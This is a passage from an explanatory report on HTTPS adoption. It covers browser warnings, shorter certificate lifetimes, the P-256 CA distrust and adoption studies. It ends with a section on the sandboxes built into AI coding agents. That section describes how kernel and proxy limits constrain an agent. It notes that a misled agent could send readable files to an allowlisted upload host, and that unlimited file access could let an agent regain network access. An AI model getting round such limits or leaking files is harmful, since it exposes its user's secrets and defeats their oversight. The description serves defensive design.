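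Users can switch the prompt off, and companies can exempt HTTP sites that their employees need. Safari, Firefox and Edge also try HTTPS first, but they leave the warning optional. Vela's worry about people changing browsers could still apply, though users have much less reason to leave when they see so few prompts.

### Objections to the pressure

Some website owners objected to Google's role more than to encryption. Dave Winer, a software developer and early blogger, kept his sites on HTTP. *Google's HTTP "Not Secure" Warning* (Tsai, 2018) quotes a post in which he wrote that Google was a guest on the web and that "guests don't make the rules". Google had unusual power to make rules for the web, because Chrome accounted for 57 per cent of desktop requests to Cloudflare's network in February 2018 and Google also controlled search rankings. Cloudflare, which supported the warnings, thought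 Google's main motive was commercial, because people who feel safe online spend more time with Google's advertisements and services.

In a passage Willison quoted, Troy Hunt replied that Mozilla and other organisations were also pushing for HTTPS, and that they were fixing a weakness the web had had for years. Google had also published its proposal more than three years before it labelled every HTTP page, and had asked for comments on public mailing lists. These points answer the complaint that Google acted alone or without notice, but not Winer's complaint about who gets to decide, because site owners could comment but had no vote.

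The case for the warnings themselves is stronger. Visitors to an HTTP site risk interception even though they didn't choose HTTP. Winer's posts were public, so he had little reason to hide them, but somebody on the network could still insert advertisements or malicious scripts into them, as the devices in Egypt did to ordinary pages. Browser makers could tell visitors about this risk. They also left HTTP sites accessible, and even the 2026 prompt lets people continue.

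Critics also worried about old and small sites. Winer pointed out, in a passage from Slashdot's *Is Google's Promotion of HTTPS Misguided?*, that much of the web consists of archives that nobody maintains, so nobody would convert them to HTTPS. He also argued that extra requirements would discourage people from running their own servers. Pixel Envy's *In Defence of Surfing the Insecure Web* quotes his fear that only "super nerds" would be able to put up sites. A writer on downes.ca expected the warnings, which he compared to police tape, to scare visitors away from a blog he had stopped posting to in 2007.

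Hunt replied in a July 2018 guest post on Cloudflare's blog that the sites whose owners questioned HTTPS were usually the easiest to convert, and that putting one behind Cloudflare could take five minutes. That is a fair answer for a simple blog with an active owner, but Cloudflare's easiest setup left the connection to the origin server unencrypted and made the owner dependent on Cloudflare. Converting a blog could also mean correcting years of links and images. Let's Encrypt and hosting companies have since made running an HTTPS site much easier than Winer feared.

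Some abandoned archives moved to HTTPS because their hosting company converted all its customers' sites. Nobody has a good solution for the rest. Their owners have died or lost interest, so a warning only deters readers. This objection to warnings has become stronger since 2018, because a new visitor now has to get past a full-page prompt, whereas the earlier warning was a few grey words.

HTTPS itself also harmed people on very poor connections. Meyer (2018), in *Securing Web Sites Made Them Less Accessible*, described teaching web development at a school in rural Uganda in July 2018. Wikipedia took 15 to 20 seconds to start appearing, and sometimes nearly a minute. The school's satellite link had a delay of at least half a second. It also typically lost 50 to 80 per cent of its data packets and had a monthly data limit (Kadlec, 2018, *On HTTPS and Hard Questions*).

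The school had set up a shared cache of popular pages, but HTTPS stopped it from storing them, a problem Bowman had complained about in 2014, so each student had to fetch them over the satellite link. TLS 1.2's two extra round trips would have added about a second even without packet loss.

Network engineers disagreed about how much caching could help. In a mailing-list discussion about a village with a slow connection, Andrey (2018) doubted that caching would make much difference unless the whole village used the same website, and suggested combining several slow connections instead. But a class of students opening the same lesson is close to that case, and a remote school may have only one connection available.

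Chromium's answers to common objections recommend CDNs for site operators worried about load, but a CDN's servers are usually on the far side of the satellite link. A school can install its own certificate on its computers so that its cache can decrypt and store pages. The cache could then also decrypt the students' passwords and messages, and anyone who broke into it could read them.

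## Automatic renewal under test: shorter lifetimes and the withdrawal of P-256 authorities

Switching to HTTPS removes the warnings browsers show on plain HTTP pages, but browsers show a full-page warning if a site's certificate expires. Site owners therefore need renewal to work every time, and CAs will soon require it more often. Two changes in early 2027 will test the software that renews certificates. Let's Encrypt will shorten its certificates' lifetime in February, and in March Chrome will stop trusting a group of CA keys that about a quarter of today's certificates depend on.

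### Why Let's Encrypt chose 90 days

When Let's Encrypt opened in 2015, its certificates lasted 90 days, while commercial CAs were selling certificates that lasted a year or more. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* describes 90 days as a compromise, short enough to push owners strongly towards automation but long enough to let them renew by hand, which many still had to do because ACME clients were new. Let's Encrypt cared more about making HTTPS possible for everyone than about getting owners to automate.

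A short lifetime also limits the harm from a stolen private key. A thief who copies the key for bakery.example can impersonate the bakery to anyone whose connection he can intercept, until the certificate expires. Suppose the bakery's client replaces each certificate two-thirds of the way through its lifetime *L*, and the theft is equally likely on any day. On average the certificate is then *L*/3 old when the thief gets the key, which leaves him

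> *L* − *L*/3 = 2*L*/3

That is 60 days for a 90-day certificate, 30 days for a 45-day one and four days for a six-day one. The benefit disappears if the client keeps the same key pair when it renews, because the server sends its new certificate to every visitor, so the thief can get a copy and use it with the stolen key.

An owner who discovers the theft can ask the CA to cancel, or revoke, the certificate, but browsers may continue to accept it. Some browsers used to check each certificate with the CA when connecting. If the CA did not respond, they usually connected anyway, because otherwise a fault at the CA would have cut people off from millions of sites. A thief who could intercept the connection could also block this check. Browsers can instead download lists of revoked certificates, but a full list has to include every one that has not yet expired, so it can become very long. Shorter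 certificate lifetimes shorten these lists. They also help when nobody has noticed the theft and so nobody has requested revocation.

### The move to 45 days

The CA/Browser Forum's rules set a maximum lifetime for every public CA. Encryption Consulting, a company that advises businesses on certificates, gives the industry's steps, and Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives the CA's own:

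| From | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Owners can already choose 45-day or six-day certificates. Let's Encrypt will not revoke any valid certificates when the default changes. The last 90-day certificate should expire on 11 May 2027 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026).

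A client that renews each certificate two-thirds of the way through its lifetime does so about six times a year with 90-day certificates and 12 times with 45-day ones. Software can handle the additional renewals with almost no extra work. Let's Encrypt advises against renewing by hand. If each manual renewal took an hour, the low end of Barnes and colleagues' estimate for obtaining and installing a certificate, the owner of one website would spend 12 hours a year renewing 45-day certificates.

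The CA will also have to process twice as many renewal requests. A company with 15,000 certificates now makes about 250 renewals a day and will make about 500 when it renews every 30 days. That is more than Let's Encrypt's limit of 300 new orders a day, but Hoffman-Andrews, in *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits*, assures large customers that renewals do not count towards the limit.

Let's Encrypt is also reducing how long it accepts an earlier proof that an account controls a domain. The period is 30 days now and will fall to ten days in February 2027 and seven hours in 2028. Most clients will work as before, because they already prove control again at each renewal. The change matters more to owners who cannot automate that proof, and Let's Encrypt says automating it is the hardest part for many of its users. DNS-PERSIST-01 would help them once it is available, because it relies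 on one lasting DNS record.

### When a fixed schedule fails

Some owners automated renewal years ago with a scheduled job that runs at a fixed interval. If the interval is longer than the certificate's lifetime, the site has an expired certificate until the next run:

> days expired = days between renewals − certificate lifetime

A job that renews a certificate every 60 days has 30 days to spare if certificates last 90 days. If they last 45 days, each one expires 15 days before the job replaces it. Visitors see a warning during those 15 days, so the site is broken for a quarter of the year even though the job never fails.

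| Renewal schedule | 90-day certificate | 64-day certificate | 45-day certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 days | 30 days to spare | 4 days to spare | Expired for 15 days |
| Every 80 days | 10 days to spare | Expired for 16 days | Expired for 35 days |
| Two-thirds of the lifetime | 30 days to spare | 21 days to spare | 15 days to spare |

The 80-day job will fail first. If it renews on 10 February 2027, the new certificate expires on 15 April, but the job does not run again until 1 May. Let's Encrypt tells owners to search their scripts for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83, and to renew at about two-thirds of the lifetime instead.

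Even owners who follow this advice will have less time to deal with a fault. If Let's Encrypt had a long outage, a client would have 15 days to keep trying to renew instead of 30, and only two days with a six-day certificate. Shorter lifetimes protect visitors better against stolen keys but make sites more dependent on the CA being available.

### Letting the CA choose the date

ACME Renewal Information (ARI) lets the CA tell each client when to renew. Gable, in *RFC 9773*, the standard that defines it, recommends roughly this procedure:

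1. The client asks the CA when to renew a particular certificate.
2. The CA replies with the start and end of a suggested period. It can add a link to an explanation.
3. The client picks a random time within that period and renews then, or immediately if the time has already passed.
4. While it waits, the client asks again at an interval the CA sets, such as every six hours, in case the CA has changed the dates.

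The random choice spreads requests out so a million clients don't all contact the CA at midnight. With ARI, the CA can also shorten certificate lifetimes without breaking clients' renewal schedules, because the clients don't rely on a hard-coded number of days.

The CA can use the same mechanism in an emergency by suggesting a renewal period that has already ended. Gable gives the example of a CA that must revoke certificates within 24 hours of hearing about a problem. It might investigate for 12 hours, then give clients six hours to collect the new dates and six more to renew. Let's Encrypt did not have this mechanism when it revoked certificates en masse in January 2022.

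ARI helps only if the client supports it and is running. A client that runs once a week could miss a 24-hour emergency, and one whose clock is slow may treat a past date as still in the future. Even when a client renews on time, the server keeps presenting the old certificate until it loads the new one, so Let's Encrypt advises owners to automate that step too and to set up alerts for failures.

Owners who renew Let's Encrypt certificates by hand no longer get expiry reminders by email. Bortzmeyer (2025) points out in *RFC 9773 : ACME Renewal Information (ARI) Extension* that Let's Encrypt told its users it would stop sending the reminders because ARI was a better system. ARI is better for software, but it doesn't help someone who renews from a calendar entry.

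### How often certificates cause outages

Evidence on recent outages is thin. Encryption Consulting cites a July 2025 survey by DigiCert, a large CA, in which nearly half of enterprises reported certificate-related downtime in the past year. Both companies profit from concern about certificates, and the figure does not show how long the outages lasted or how many involved manual renewal.

The figure also does not mean that renewal usually fails. Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates and renews each of them six times a year, and one renewal in 10,000 goes wrong badly enough to take a site down. The chance of at least one outage in a year is

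> 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^6,000 ≈ 45%

With 45-day certificates the company would make 12,000 renewals a year, and the chance would rise to about 70 per cent. Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals that can fail, so large organisations need more reliable automation to keep outages at the same level. A small site with one certificate, renewed 12 times a year with the same failure rate, would have an outage about once in 800 years. An outdated renewal schedule or a forgotten password for the DNS provider is more likely to cause it problems.

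### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other US authorities said AI companies had disclosed findings that affected cryptography already in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs will not remove them. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods.

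Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which algorithm is weaker than people thought. Most of the speculation concerns P-256, an elliptic curve that websites and CAs use to make ECDSA keys. An attacker who could calculate a CA's private key from its public key could sign certificates for any domain. Shorter certificate lifetimes would not prevent this, because the attacker could keep signing new certificates for as long as browsers trusted the CA's key.

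AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that the cryptographers Alfred Menezes and Filippo Valsorda pointed to P-256. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, though he did not know the details. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that nobody has confirmed this. It adds that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than it was designed to be, even if nobody can exploit the weakness in practice.

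Mozilla wrote of a significant advance in using ordinary computers to attack at least one widely used system, and thought well-funded governments might be able to carry out such an attack. But it told Reuters that it had no inside information, so its statement does not confirm Schneier's report.

Google then acted against P-256 without explaining why it had singled out that curve. It may know something about the curve that it hasn't disclosed, or it may just be following the NSA, whose approved list has excluded P-256 since 2015. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, saw no sign in the browser makers' announcements that they believed anyone could break P-256 in practice today.

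### What Chrome will reject

Google announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting CAs' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Visitors will then see a full-page warning if any CA in the certificate chain a site sends, including the root, has a P-256 key. For now, Chrome will not check the site's own key, so a site can keep its P-256 key if no CA above it has one.

Chrome will reject the keys themselves, so every certificate that depends on them will stop working at once, regardless of its age. When Google stopped trusting two other CAs in 2025 for repeatedly breaking the rules, Chrome rejected only certificates issued from about 1 August that year, and older ones worked until they expired.

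Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, examined the certificates of all the CAs that Chrome trusts for websites. He found 340 with P-256 keys, which belong to eight of the 43 organisations in Chrome's root program. By his count, 23 per cent of unexpired website certificates depend on them. Google's own figure is about 25 per cent. Hurst also counted how many of each organisation's elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256, which gives some idea of who already has another chain to issue from:

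| Organisation | Share of all unexpired certificates | Intermediates on P-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% | 9 of 9 |
| Sectigo | 5.8% | 248 of 278 |
| SSL.com | 2.0% | 4 of 52 |
| Five others together | under 0.1% | 76 of 166 |

Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, has the most certificates to move, and one of its intermediates issued 65 per cent of the affected certificates. Hurst, who founded it, explains that it chose P-256 for speed. P-256 signatures were shorter than those of the larger P-384 curve, and browsers could check them faster. P-384 seemed to offer little extra protection, because experts expected a quantum computer to break both curves together. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) says that Google Trust Services now recommends certificates from its RSA chain instead.

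Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web, does not have to migrate anything, because its elliptic-curve roots and intermediates use 384-bit keys and its other CA keys are RSA. It recommends that ACME clients also start requesting 384-bit keys for websites, or 3,072-bit keys if they use RSA, and it may use larger keys for its own RSA intermediates. Portnoy and Warren published instructions for existing Certbot users.

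Other browser makers have set different dates or none. According to *Chrome sperrt ab März Zertifikate mit P-256-CA* (Cornelißen, 2026), Microsoft will stop trusting P-256 roots in Windows on 23 February and in Edge on 15 March. Mozilla wants to talk to the CAs before it sets a deadline.

### Why CAs have to switch by mid-January

Google gave 102 days' notice. Most certificates now last 90 days or less, and Cornelißen reports that more than 99 per cent of the affected ones will expire before the deadline. If the web still relied on one-year certificates with evenly spread renewal dates, only about 28 per cent would expire in that time, and somebody would have to replace the rest early.

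The danger is that a client will renew on time and get another certificate from the same P-256 key. A 90-day certificate issued before 15 December will expire before Chrome's deadline of 15 March. One issued later will still be valid on that date, so the client has to replace it before then. A client that renews at day 60 will meet the deadline only if the CA issued the certificate before about 14 January. For a client that renews at day 80, the cutoff is 25 December.

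Suppose the bakery's hosting company gets a certificate on 20 January from a CA that still uses its P-256 key. The certificate is valid until 20 April, and the client plans to renew it on 21 March. From 15 March, Chrome will show a warning to everyone who opens the bakery's site, and will keep showing it for six days unless somebody intervenes. CAs therefore need to stop issuing from P-256 keys about two months before Chrome's deadline. Hurst says that some of the CAs' work falls in the first half of December, when many companies avoid changing their systems before the holidays.

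A CA that switches late can still use ARI to bring renewals forward. *ACME ARI* (Gable, 2024) lists Google Trust Services as already running an early version, so that CA could tell clients to replace any remaining P-256 certificates before March. Clients without ARI would keep to their old schedule, so their owners would have to start a renewal themselves.

Hurst expects most sites to change over at an ordinary renewal without anyone noticing. Those who do notice will probably be owners who bought a certificate with a lifetime of up to 200 days and installed it by hand, and companies whose apps accept only one particular intermediate. Those apps will stop connecting when the CA switches to a new intermediate, even if the website's renewal works.

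Nobody will know how well this has worked until the deadline passes. Google has also warned that further changes could follow with less notice. A ban on P-256 keys in websites' own certificates would be much harder, because a little more than half of the certificates issued in November contain one, according to figures the security company Netwrix gave Reuters. Eight organisations can replace the CA keys, but websites' keys come from ACME clients and hosting companies' software, all of which would have to generate a different kind of key.

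## Which measures raised HTTPS use, and where it stayed costly

The measures described so far took effect within a few years of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each one raised HTTPS use. Thompson and colleagues report that HTTPS's share of Chrome page loads rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent around 2020, and has mostly levelled off since. The dates rule out some explanations for the rise, and studies of particular groups of websites help in assessing the others.

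### What the dates can show

| Measure | Date | Stage of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's free certificates | September 2014 | Before most of it |
| US government order to federal websites | June 2015 | Early |
| Let's Encrypt opens to the public | December 2015 | Early |
| WordPress.com and other hosts switch HTTPS on | From April 2016 | Early to middle |
| Chrome's first "Not secure" labels | January 2017 | Middle |
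| Labels on all HTTP pages | July 2018 | Late |
| TLS 1.3 standard | August 2018 | Late |
| Chrome's permission prompt for everyone | October 2026 | After it |

Like TLS 1.3, the 2018 labels came too late to explain the first half of the rise. The earlier measures overlapped, and site owners could act on an announced change months before it took effect, so the dates don't show how much each measure contributed. The table also leaves out other possible causes. Felt and colleagues trace the campaign for HTTPS to public reports of surveillance and tampering. Traffic was already shifting before Let's Encrypt opened. On one Japanese network link, HTTPS's share of web traffic grew from around 20 per cent in January 2014 to around 40 per cent three years later.

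A browser's percentage of page loads over HTTPS can also change when no website has changed. If people read Facebook in an app instead of in Chrome, Chrome loses HTTPS page loads and its percentage falls. Felt and colleagues think this was the main reason Android lagged behind desktop computers. Firefox's percentage dipped at weekends, perhaps because people visited fewer work and school sites.

*The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) lists free certificates, limits on browser features and search ranking among the likely causes of the doubling in HTTPS use it reports for Firefox between 2016 and 2019. It does not try to separate their effects.

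One browser default has a before-and-after measurement. In 2025 Firefox began trying HTTPS first for every page, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q1* (2025) reports that HTTPS requests rose by at least 1.5 per cent. The gain was small, but few HTTP pages remained by then, and users did not have to do anything. Only about two million people ever turned on Firefox's stricter optional mode, which warns before opening an HTTP page, and about a third of them turned it off again.

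### Page loads, sites and certificates

Measured HTTPS use depends heavily on what one counts. Felt and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who each search Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine results, all on HTTP sites. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads uses HTTPS. Bob returns to the search page after each result, so half of his do.

The researchers' measurements from February 2017 vary just as widely:

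| What they counted | Share with HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Time Americans spent on pages in Chrome on Windows | 76% |
| Pages Americans loaded in Chrome on Windows | 63% |
| 100 most popular websites that offered HTTPS | 87% |
| Top million websites that offered HTTPS | 40% |
| Top million websites that used it by default | 10% |
| Servers found by scanning the internet | 10% |

(The paper's discussion puts the second-last figure at 17 per cent, but its own measurements give 10.)

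Popular sites adopted HTTPS sooner, and they receive most of the visits. Suppose people open 10,000 pages a day, 9,000 of them on one search engine and the rest on 99 blogs. If the search engine switches to HTTPS, the share of page loads using HTTPS rises by 90 percentage points, but the share of sites using it rises by one. Switching all the blogs instead would add ten points to the share of page loads and 99 to the share of sites.

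Let's Encrypt mostly served small sites such as blogs. In January 2019 it had issued 57 per cent of all valid certificates, but Aas and colleagues found that its certificates accounted for under 4 per cent of full handshakes by users of Firefox's test version. None of the 100 most popular sites used it until Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, switched that July.

Free certificates can therefore directly explain only a small part of the rise in HTTPS page loads. Large sites contributed more, and many of them already had certificates. Among 100 popular sites that Google did not own, the share offering HTTPS rose from 39 to 54 per cent in the year to February 2017, while the share using it by default rose from 24 to 44 per cent. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among large sites to public demand and new browser features that required HTTPS, and the growth among smaller sites to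 Let's Encrypt and hosting platforms. These are informed judgements that they did not test. Let's Encrypt probably also raised HTTPS page loads indirectly, by removing an obstacle to Chrome's labels.

Counts of certificates and sites can overstate how much of the web works over HTTPS. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016), from Carnegie Mellon University, found that only 54 per cent of domains used the Let's Encrypt certificates they obtained. Most scans check only a site's front page. Paracha, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in *A Deeper Look at Web Content Availability and Consistency over HTTP/S*, followed up to 250 links on each of about 68,000 sites whose front pages supported HTTPS. On 1.5 per cent of the sites, at least one page was available only over HTTP. On 3.7 per cent, at least one address led to substantially different content over HTTPS, such as the server's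 default page.

Counting every request gives some of the highest figures for HTTPS use, because one page can trigger hundreds of requests for images and scripts, many to large companies' servers. According to Web Almanac, over 98.8 per cent of requests on mobile connections used HTTPS in 2025.

### What distinguished the small sites that switched

In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues looked for features that small sites with HTTPS had in common. In August 2017 they scanned the top million sites and found HTTPS on 60 per cent of the top 10,000 but 45 per cent of the rest.

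A site's age was a poor predictor of whether it had HTTPS, although they had expected newer sites to do better. Its server software was a poor predictor too. Certbot could set up HTTPS automatically on Apache and on nginx, another common web server, yet small sites running either server still lagged well behind popular ones.

The choice of hosting company mattered more. Among the less popular sites, 81 per cent of those on Cloudflare had HTTPS, compared with 24 per cent of those on GoDaddy and 25 per cent of those that ran their own servers. The researchers opened accounts at eight companies to see what customers had to do to get HTTPS. Cloudflare switched it on automatically for free. GoDaddy left it out of its cheapest website builder and charged extra for it on other plans.

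Differences in policy probably explain only part of the gap between Cloudflare and GoDaddy, because site owners who care about security may be more likely to choose Cloudflare. The French company OVH also switched HTTPS on automatically, but only 49 per cent of its less popular sites had it, perhaps because the default applied only to new sites.

Price mattered too. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free, supplied 17 per cent of the small sites' certificates but 4 per cent of the popular ones'. Of the small sites that changed certificate authority, 29 per cent moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 8 per cent of the popular sites that changed. Mirian and colleagues calculated that if the 20 largest hosts of small sites converted all their customers, the share of small sites using HTTPS would rise by 29 percentage points.

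### Following 141,000 domains

Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 domains that were among the top million in every snapshot from 2015 to 2019. The last column below adds up their figures for all the other CAs:

| Snapshot | Without TLS | Let's Encrypt | Other CAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 62,142 | 0 | 79,347 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 | 84,879 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 | 84,780 |
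| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 | 93,047 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 | 90,896 |

Between January 2016 and February 2017, the number of domains without TLS fell by about 7,800, and Let's Encrypt gained almost exactly as many. Over the next 11 months the number fell by 18,400, and the other CAs gained over 8,000 domains as well. Chrome's first labels appeared that year and would have pushed owners towards HTTPS whichever CA they used. But HTTPS was also becoming easier to get through hosting companies and CDNs, so the timing does not prove that the labels caused the faster fall.

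Another figure in the paper suggests that Let's Encrypt contributed much less to HTTPS adoption. Of 94,000 sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and now use Let's Encrypt, 75 per cent previously had HTTPS through a different CA. These 94,000 sites cannot all be among the 141,000 tracked domains, because only 30,229 of those domains used Let's Encrypt. The paper does not explain the difference.

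The two results can still be compatible. The number of tracked domains without TLS fell by 41,780 in all. If every Let's Encrypt domain in the group was new to HTTPS, Let's Encrypt accounts for 72 per cent of that fall:

> 30,229 ÷ 41,780 ≈ 72%

If three-quarters of them already had HTTPS, it accounts for only 18 per cent:

> 0.25 × 30,229 ÷ 41,780 ≈ 18%

So other CAs brought in at least 28 per cent of the net increase, and possibly most of it. Sites that stay popular for four years are also atypical. Aas and colleagues say that across the whole web, most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt were new to HTTPS.

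### The US government's order

In June 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS on all their public websites. The order also required HSTS, a website's instruction to browsers never to connect to it over plain HTTP. A government technology team, 18F, scanned about 1,000 main .gov domains roughly once a week to track the result.

The share of government domains with HSTS rose from 2 per cent to 43 per cent in 18 months, and HTTPS went from a clear minority of the domains to a clear majority. In October 2016, about 33 per cent of the top million websites supported HTTPS and 3 per cent had HSTS, close to the government's starting levels.

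18F concludes that the order was essential. Its team had helped agencies comply, so it was judging its own work, and federal agencies differ from the average website in staff and budget. But the timing supports its conclusion, since HSTS use rose sharply in December 2016 as the deadline arrived. Agencies' technical questions were also often about how to improve their results in the government's monitoring. A public website showed the scan results, and agencies' security chiefs received reports directly.

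The gains were smaller on about 26,000 subdomains, partly because many were abandoned or used only for testing, and agencies had no complete list of them. An order also works only if someone has authority over every site it covers, and nobody has that authority over the whole web.

### Where HTTP remains

Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla analysed four weeks of page loads from over 140 million Firefox users in early 2025. Just over 92 per cent used HTTPS, including 1.7 per cent that began as HTTP before a website's instructions or the browser upgraded them. Another 5.5 per cent went to addresses on local networks, and the remaining 2.4 per cent were ordinary HTTP.

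HTTPS's share varied more between countries than these averages show. It was 98 per cent in Denmark, 62 per cent in Uganda and 51 per cent in Sudan. It averaged 72 per cent across ten of the world's least developed countries.

The gap between countries followed a different pattern in 2017. Felt and colleagues had expected lower HTTPS use in emerging markets but did not find it. The typical Firefox user in India loaded 65 per cent of pages over HTTPS, compared with 64 per cent in Germany. The countries that lagged were in East Asia, with 37 per cent in Japan and 33 per cent in South Korea. By 2025 Japan and South Korea were both above 90 per cent, while India had reached 83 per cent and Germany 96 per cent. The two studies calculated their percentages differently, but that is unlikely to explain such large changes, and neither study established what caused them.

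Old public websites that work only over HTTP are another problem. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest that browsers could keep opening existing HTTP sites but block new ones. Browsers would then need to know when each site began, which is hard to determine. Mirian and colleagues tried to date sites using registration records and archived pages, and found that a domain's creation date could be misleading because domains change owners. Kayak.com, for example, was a blog about kayaking before it became a travel site.

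### Addresses with no single owner

Local networks account for most of the HTTP that remains. Chrome's figures for Linux, 84 per cent HTTPS with private addresses and nearly 97 per cent without them, give a rough idea of how much. If every private page uses HTTP, the private share *p* of all page loads follows from

> 0.84 ÷ (1 − *p*) = 0.97, so *p* ≈ 13%

That is more than four-fifths of the 16 per cent of page loads that use HTTP. Kerschbaumer and colleagues suspect that Linux has so many because developers and system administrators use it to work on local machines.

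If the baker's Wi-Fi router, at 192.168.0.1, requested a certificate from Let's Encrypt, the CA could not fetch a challenge file from it, because that address works only inside her own network. Even if it could, it should not issue the certificate, because she could then use it to impersonate every other device at 192.168.0.1 on other networks. Short names such as "intranet" have the same problem. Many companies use them for internal pages, so no one person controls the name and ACME has nothing to check.

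The alternatives all take work. A router can sign its own certificate, but its owner has to click through a browser warning. A company can set up a private CA and install its root certificate on every employee's computer. Some manufacturers instead give each device a unique public name. AVM, which makes Fritz!Box routers, creates a subdomain of myfritz.net for each customer who wants one, and the router gets a Let's Encrypt certificate for it. This works because AVM runs the domain and the software for the customer.

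Some public pages also stayed on HTTP because they communicate with devices at private addresses. For example, a manufacturer might run a setup page that sends commands to the customer's router, but browsers block HTTPS pages from sending requests to a device that only supports HTTP. Chrome now allows these requests if the user grants the page permission to access the local network, so the manufacturer can move the setup page to HTTPS, although the connection to the router stays unencrypted.

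### Four conditions that helped

HTTPS spread where every site could meet the same requirement, a program could check whether a site met it, each site could adopt it on its own, and somebody with influence could see which sites had not. These conditions were not enough by themselves. In 2006, browsers already supported HTTPS and anyone could see which sites lacked it, but few sites had it because it still took money and work. The conditions made it possible to remove that expense and work for millions of sites at once, and cases that lacked one of the conditions show why it mattered.

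A bank and a blog need the same kind of certificate, so a hosting company can turn on HTTPS without knowing what a site is for. Key pinning, an extra protection against false certificates, was harder to standardise. A site told browsers to accept only particular keys, and if the owner lost them, visitors could not reach the site. Each owner had to decide which keys to list and how to keep backups. Pinning also guarded against a rarer danger, so owners had less reason to use it. Felt and colleagues found pinning on 0.4 per cent of the top million sites in April 2016 and 0.5 per cent in February 2017, while HTTPS support grew from 30 to 40 per cent. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, reports that some other protections are now firmly established, while others have struggled after a decade.

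Private addresses mostly stayed on HTTP because a program cannot check who controls them, even though their owners have access to the same free CA and software as everyone else.

A website could adopt HTTPS on its own because browsers already accepted ordinary certificates, whereas DANE needed browsers and websites to change together. Aas and colleagues expect the same deadlock for proposals to record domain name ownership on a blockchain. They suggest attaching the blockchain proof to an ordinary certificate, so that existing browsers could still connect while newer software checked the proof.

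Browser makers could put pressure on sites because a browser can detect whether a site supports HTTPS just by trying to connect. The government's scanners worked in much the same way. Both test only the connection to the server that answers, which for Cloudflare's customers is Cloudflare's server, so Chrome's labels gave those customers no reason to encrypt the connection between Cloudflare and their own servers.

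## Sandboxes built into AI coding agents: defaults, speed and who pays

Several companies now build a sandbox into their coding agents, much as hosting companies built HTTPS into their services, so developers do not have to set one up themselves. In some products it is on by default. A sandbox also benefits its user directly, because an agent that can do less damage needs fewer permission prompts. But some tasks need access that the sandbox blocks.

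### How the boundary works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same access to the computer as its user unless its sandbox is on. Programs open files through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and when the sandbox is on, the kernel blocks any request that breaks the sandbox's rules. The sandbox uses the built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux, which users have to install.

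The limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so a test suite that launches ten other programs cannot give them more access than it has. The kernel checks what each program tries to do. Permission rules are weaker in this respect. Claude Code applies them to the text of a command before it runs, so they can allow a command that does more than its name suggests.

Limiting the network takes several steps, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

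1. The sandbox cuts off the command's direct connection to the network.
2. Claude Code runs a proxy, a program that relays traffic, outside the sandbox on the same computer, and tells commands to connect through it.
3. When a command asks for a host, such as registry.npmjs.org, which supplies JavaScript packages, the proxy looks for that name on an allowlist.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy makes the connection. Otherwise Claude Code normally asks the user, though a stricter setting refuses without asking.

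HTTPS encrypts most traffic between the command and the host, so the proxy can check the destination but not the contents. If a host on the allowlist accepts uploads, a misled agent could send it any file the agent can read.

The file and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unlimited network access could leak private keys, while one with unlimited file access could regain network access.

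By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost everything on the computer, including files of saved passwords, but write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. A developer who wants one boundary around everything has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or a virtual machine.

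### Defaults in Codex, Claude Code and Copilot

| | OpenAI Codex | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the local sandbox on by default? | Yes | No | No |
| Can sandboxed commands use the internet? | Only if the user approves | Only hosts the user approves | Yes |
| How does the user change this? | Choose "full access" to turn it off | Type "/sandbox" to turn it on | Select "Sandbox new sessions" to turn it on |

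Codex has the strictest defaults of the three. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs have no network access and can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. The folder that stores the project's version history is read-only. When a command needs more access, Codex prompts the user.

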